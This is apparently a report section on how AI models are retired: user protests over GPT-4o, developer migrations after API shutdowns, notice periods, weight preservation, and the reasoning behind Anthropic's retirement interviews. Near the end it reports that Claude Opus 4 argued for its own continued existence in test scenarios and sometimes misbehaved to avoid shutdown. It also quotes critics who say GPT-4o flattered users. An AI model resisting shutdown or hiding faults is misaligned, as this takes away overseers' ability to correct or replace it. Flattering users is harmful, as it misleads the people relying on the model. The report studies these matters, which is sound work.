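Users who opposed the withdrawals posted on X with the hashtag #keep4o. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with this hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu defined a set of categories and used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into them. Of the 57,419 posts with enough content to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes.

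| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

(A post could give two reasons.)

Nearly half of the classifiable posts made a specific demand. In 46 percent of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they asked for continued access to GPT-4o. Only 2 percent of classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. Wu concludes that a technically better version doesn't necessarily replace the old one for its users, and that average performance can hide losses to particular groups.

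These posts are useful evidence of why people protested, but they can't show how many of GPT-4o's users felt the same way, because they come from people who chose to join a campaign and posted about ten times each on average. Wu has so far checked only the sorting of reasons. In that check, one human reader and five AI models agreed moderately well on 200 posts.

Attachment to the model is the most common reason and the hardest to interpret, because ending that attachment could harm users or help them. OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5, and critics quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* said that GPT-4o flattered users and reinforced delusions. Following users for several months after the switch would help show whether they were better or worse off, but Wu's sample ends about six weeks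 after the retirement.

### Applications built on retired models

When a developer shuts down a model in its API, programs that request it by name get an error. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, used GitHub commits (recorded code changes) to study how open-source projects respond. Kim matched 5,139 of 22,555 commits, drawn from 17,703 projects, to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and found that only 62 percent were genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the main estimates.

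An estimated 82 percent of migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median delay was 39 days. Kim overstates the evidence in describing these applications as already failing. Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, 40 percent repaired an application in use, 45 percent were planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14 percent only tidied up a list of models. However, the data don't include projects whose owners never fixed them.

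In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, about 8 percent, the failure was silent because the program caught the error and carried on with an empty result, an apology or a fixed answer. One application identified every dog as a golden retriever, which a daily test with a picture of a poodle would have caught.

Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89 percent of migrations were late, compared with 13 percent after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API. Kim's regression implies that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by 61 to 65 percent. But the Assistants API may be a special case, because leaving it meant rewriting code, which encouraged planning. After six months' notice for an OpenAI model, 97 percent of migrations were late.

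Most migrations were small. Applications that only sent prompts to the model needed a median of six new lines of code, while those built on a fine-tuned model needed 693. Only 11 percent of migrations added a check or evaluation, so many developers may not know whether the new model works as well as the old one.

### How these costs move the cutoff

An old model is worth keeping if the probability that it is good is high enough. Switching costs lower that threshold, while serving costs, known faults and a better successor raise it. Suppose again that a good model earns 1 and a bad one loses 1. The table adds these considerations one at a time.

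| Consideration added | Lowest belief at which to keep the old model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Switching costs users 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Serving the old model costs 0.1 | 0.45 |
| The successor is worth 0.3 instead of 0 | 0.60 |
| A known fault makes a bad model lose 2 instead of 1 | 0.73 |

The developer makes this decision, but its users bear most of the switching costs. A developer that ignored those costs would use a cutoff of 0.70 instead of 0.60 in the fourth row, and would retire some models that are worth keeping overall. Competition may not correct this, since only 8 percent of the migrations in Kim's study moved to another supplier. Kim argues from this figure that developers would lose few customers by giving longer notice, but it also means they have little commercial reason to give it.

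The successor's value is also uncertain, as with the lender's challenger. Customers can compare the two models on their own tasks only while both are available. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's developer forum was looking for archived outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that expects to compare the models later should save the old model's answers before the shutdown.

### Notice periods

Developers promise different minimum notice periods for models in their APIs:

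| Developer | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, possibly two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Google | An earliest shutdown date for generally available Gemini models, and two weeks' notice for previews |

OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires generally available models, but allows itself to give less for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that the remaining fixed versions of GPT-4o would leave the API three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice in its list of retirements.

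According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the API on 30 November 2026 after 61 days' notice, close to the minimum. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, so customers can plan before the formal notice arrives.

### Preserved weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they largely determine its behaviour. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says this avoids "irreversibly closing any doors".

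A retired model whose weights are preserved is closer to a paused one, because the developer can still test it offline and bring it back if the result is good. A strong successor reduces the value of this option. In the first example, the option is worth 1.35 if the alternative yields nothing, but only 0.135 if a successor earns 0.9 per period. The smaller value may still justify storing the weights, which Anthropic describes as cheap, but not the cost of keeping the model available to everyone. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number. A reader of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* on the forum LessWrong questioned this, pointing out that OpenAI offered around 100 models in its API.

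Saving a model's weights doesn't preserve everything that made it useful. A chat product also depends on its instructions, safety filters, memory and rules for choosing between models. Once the model is withdrawn, users adapt to its replacement and companies rewrite their software. The developer also stops getting evidence from everyday use, so a later trial would need new users, whose needs may have changed. Outside researchers lose access unless the developer grants it.

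Even public access to a model may not preserve the version people want back, as happened with GPT-4o. In February 2026, OpenAI also removed the API model that had matched the latest ChatGPT version. Wu found that, as of August, OpenAI hadn't offered a fixed copy of that version, and the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o available dated from November 2024. So users who tried to recreate their old assistant through the API were working with a different version.

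In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's promise for going beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs, but said practical access to older models was still missing. Anthropic has since made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service, and to others through the API on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise to keep other models available in this way.

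### Retirement interviews and model welfare

Anthropic also promises to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its own retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic introduced both. Claude Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but don't edit.

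Safety is one of Anthropic's reasons for preserving model weights and interviewing models. In fictional test scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, it argued for its continued existence, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid being shut down. If retirement is less final, a model may have less reason to resist it or to hide faults during an evaluation. This is plausible, but Anthropic's announcement reports no experiment showing that preserved weights or interviews reduced such behaviour.

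The other reason, which Anthropic calls its most speculative, is welfare. Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and retirement might affect them. Anthropic says it is uncertain about this and presents the measures as a precaution. An inexpensive precaution can be worthwhile even if the chance that a model's interests matter is small. If the benefit to a model whose interests matter would be worth 1,000 times the cost, the precaution is justified whenever that chance is above 0.1 percent. But nobody knows whether 1,000 is a reasonable figure, and the argument is much weaker for expensive measures, such as serving every old model indefinitely.

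It is also unclear what a model with interests would want. Stored weights don't run, so keeping them would do little for a model that valued continued activity. Another LessWrong reader therefore suggested restarting old models from time to time. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* objects to the whole approach in its headline, and a newsletter could indeed encourage readers to attribute feelings to a model because of how it writes.

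The interviews are weak evidence either way. Anthropic acknowledges that the context and the model's trust in the company can bias its answers. Anthropic also regards training models to respond more positively to retirement as part of the solution. Suppose that, after such training, a model with no stake in its retirement answers calmly 95 percent of the time and a model with a stake does so 90 percent of the time. A calm answer then multiplies the odds that the model has a stake by about 0.95, so Anthropic learns almost nothing from it about the model's welfare.
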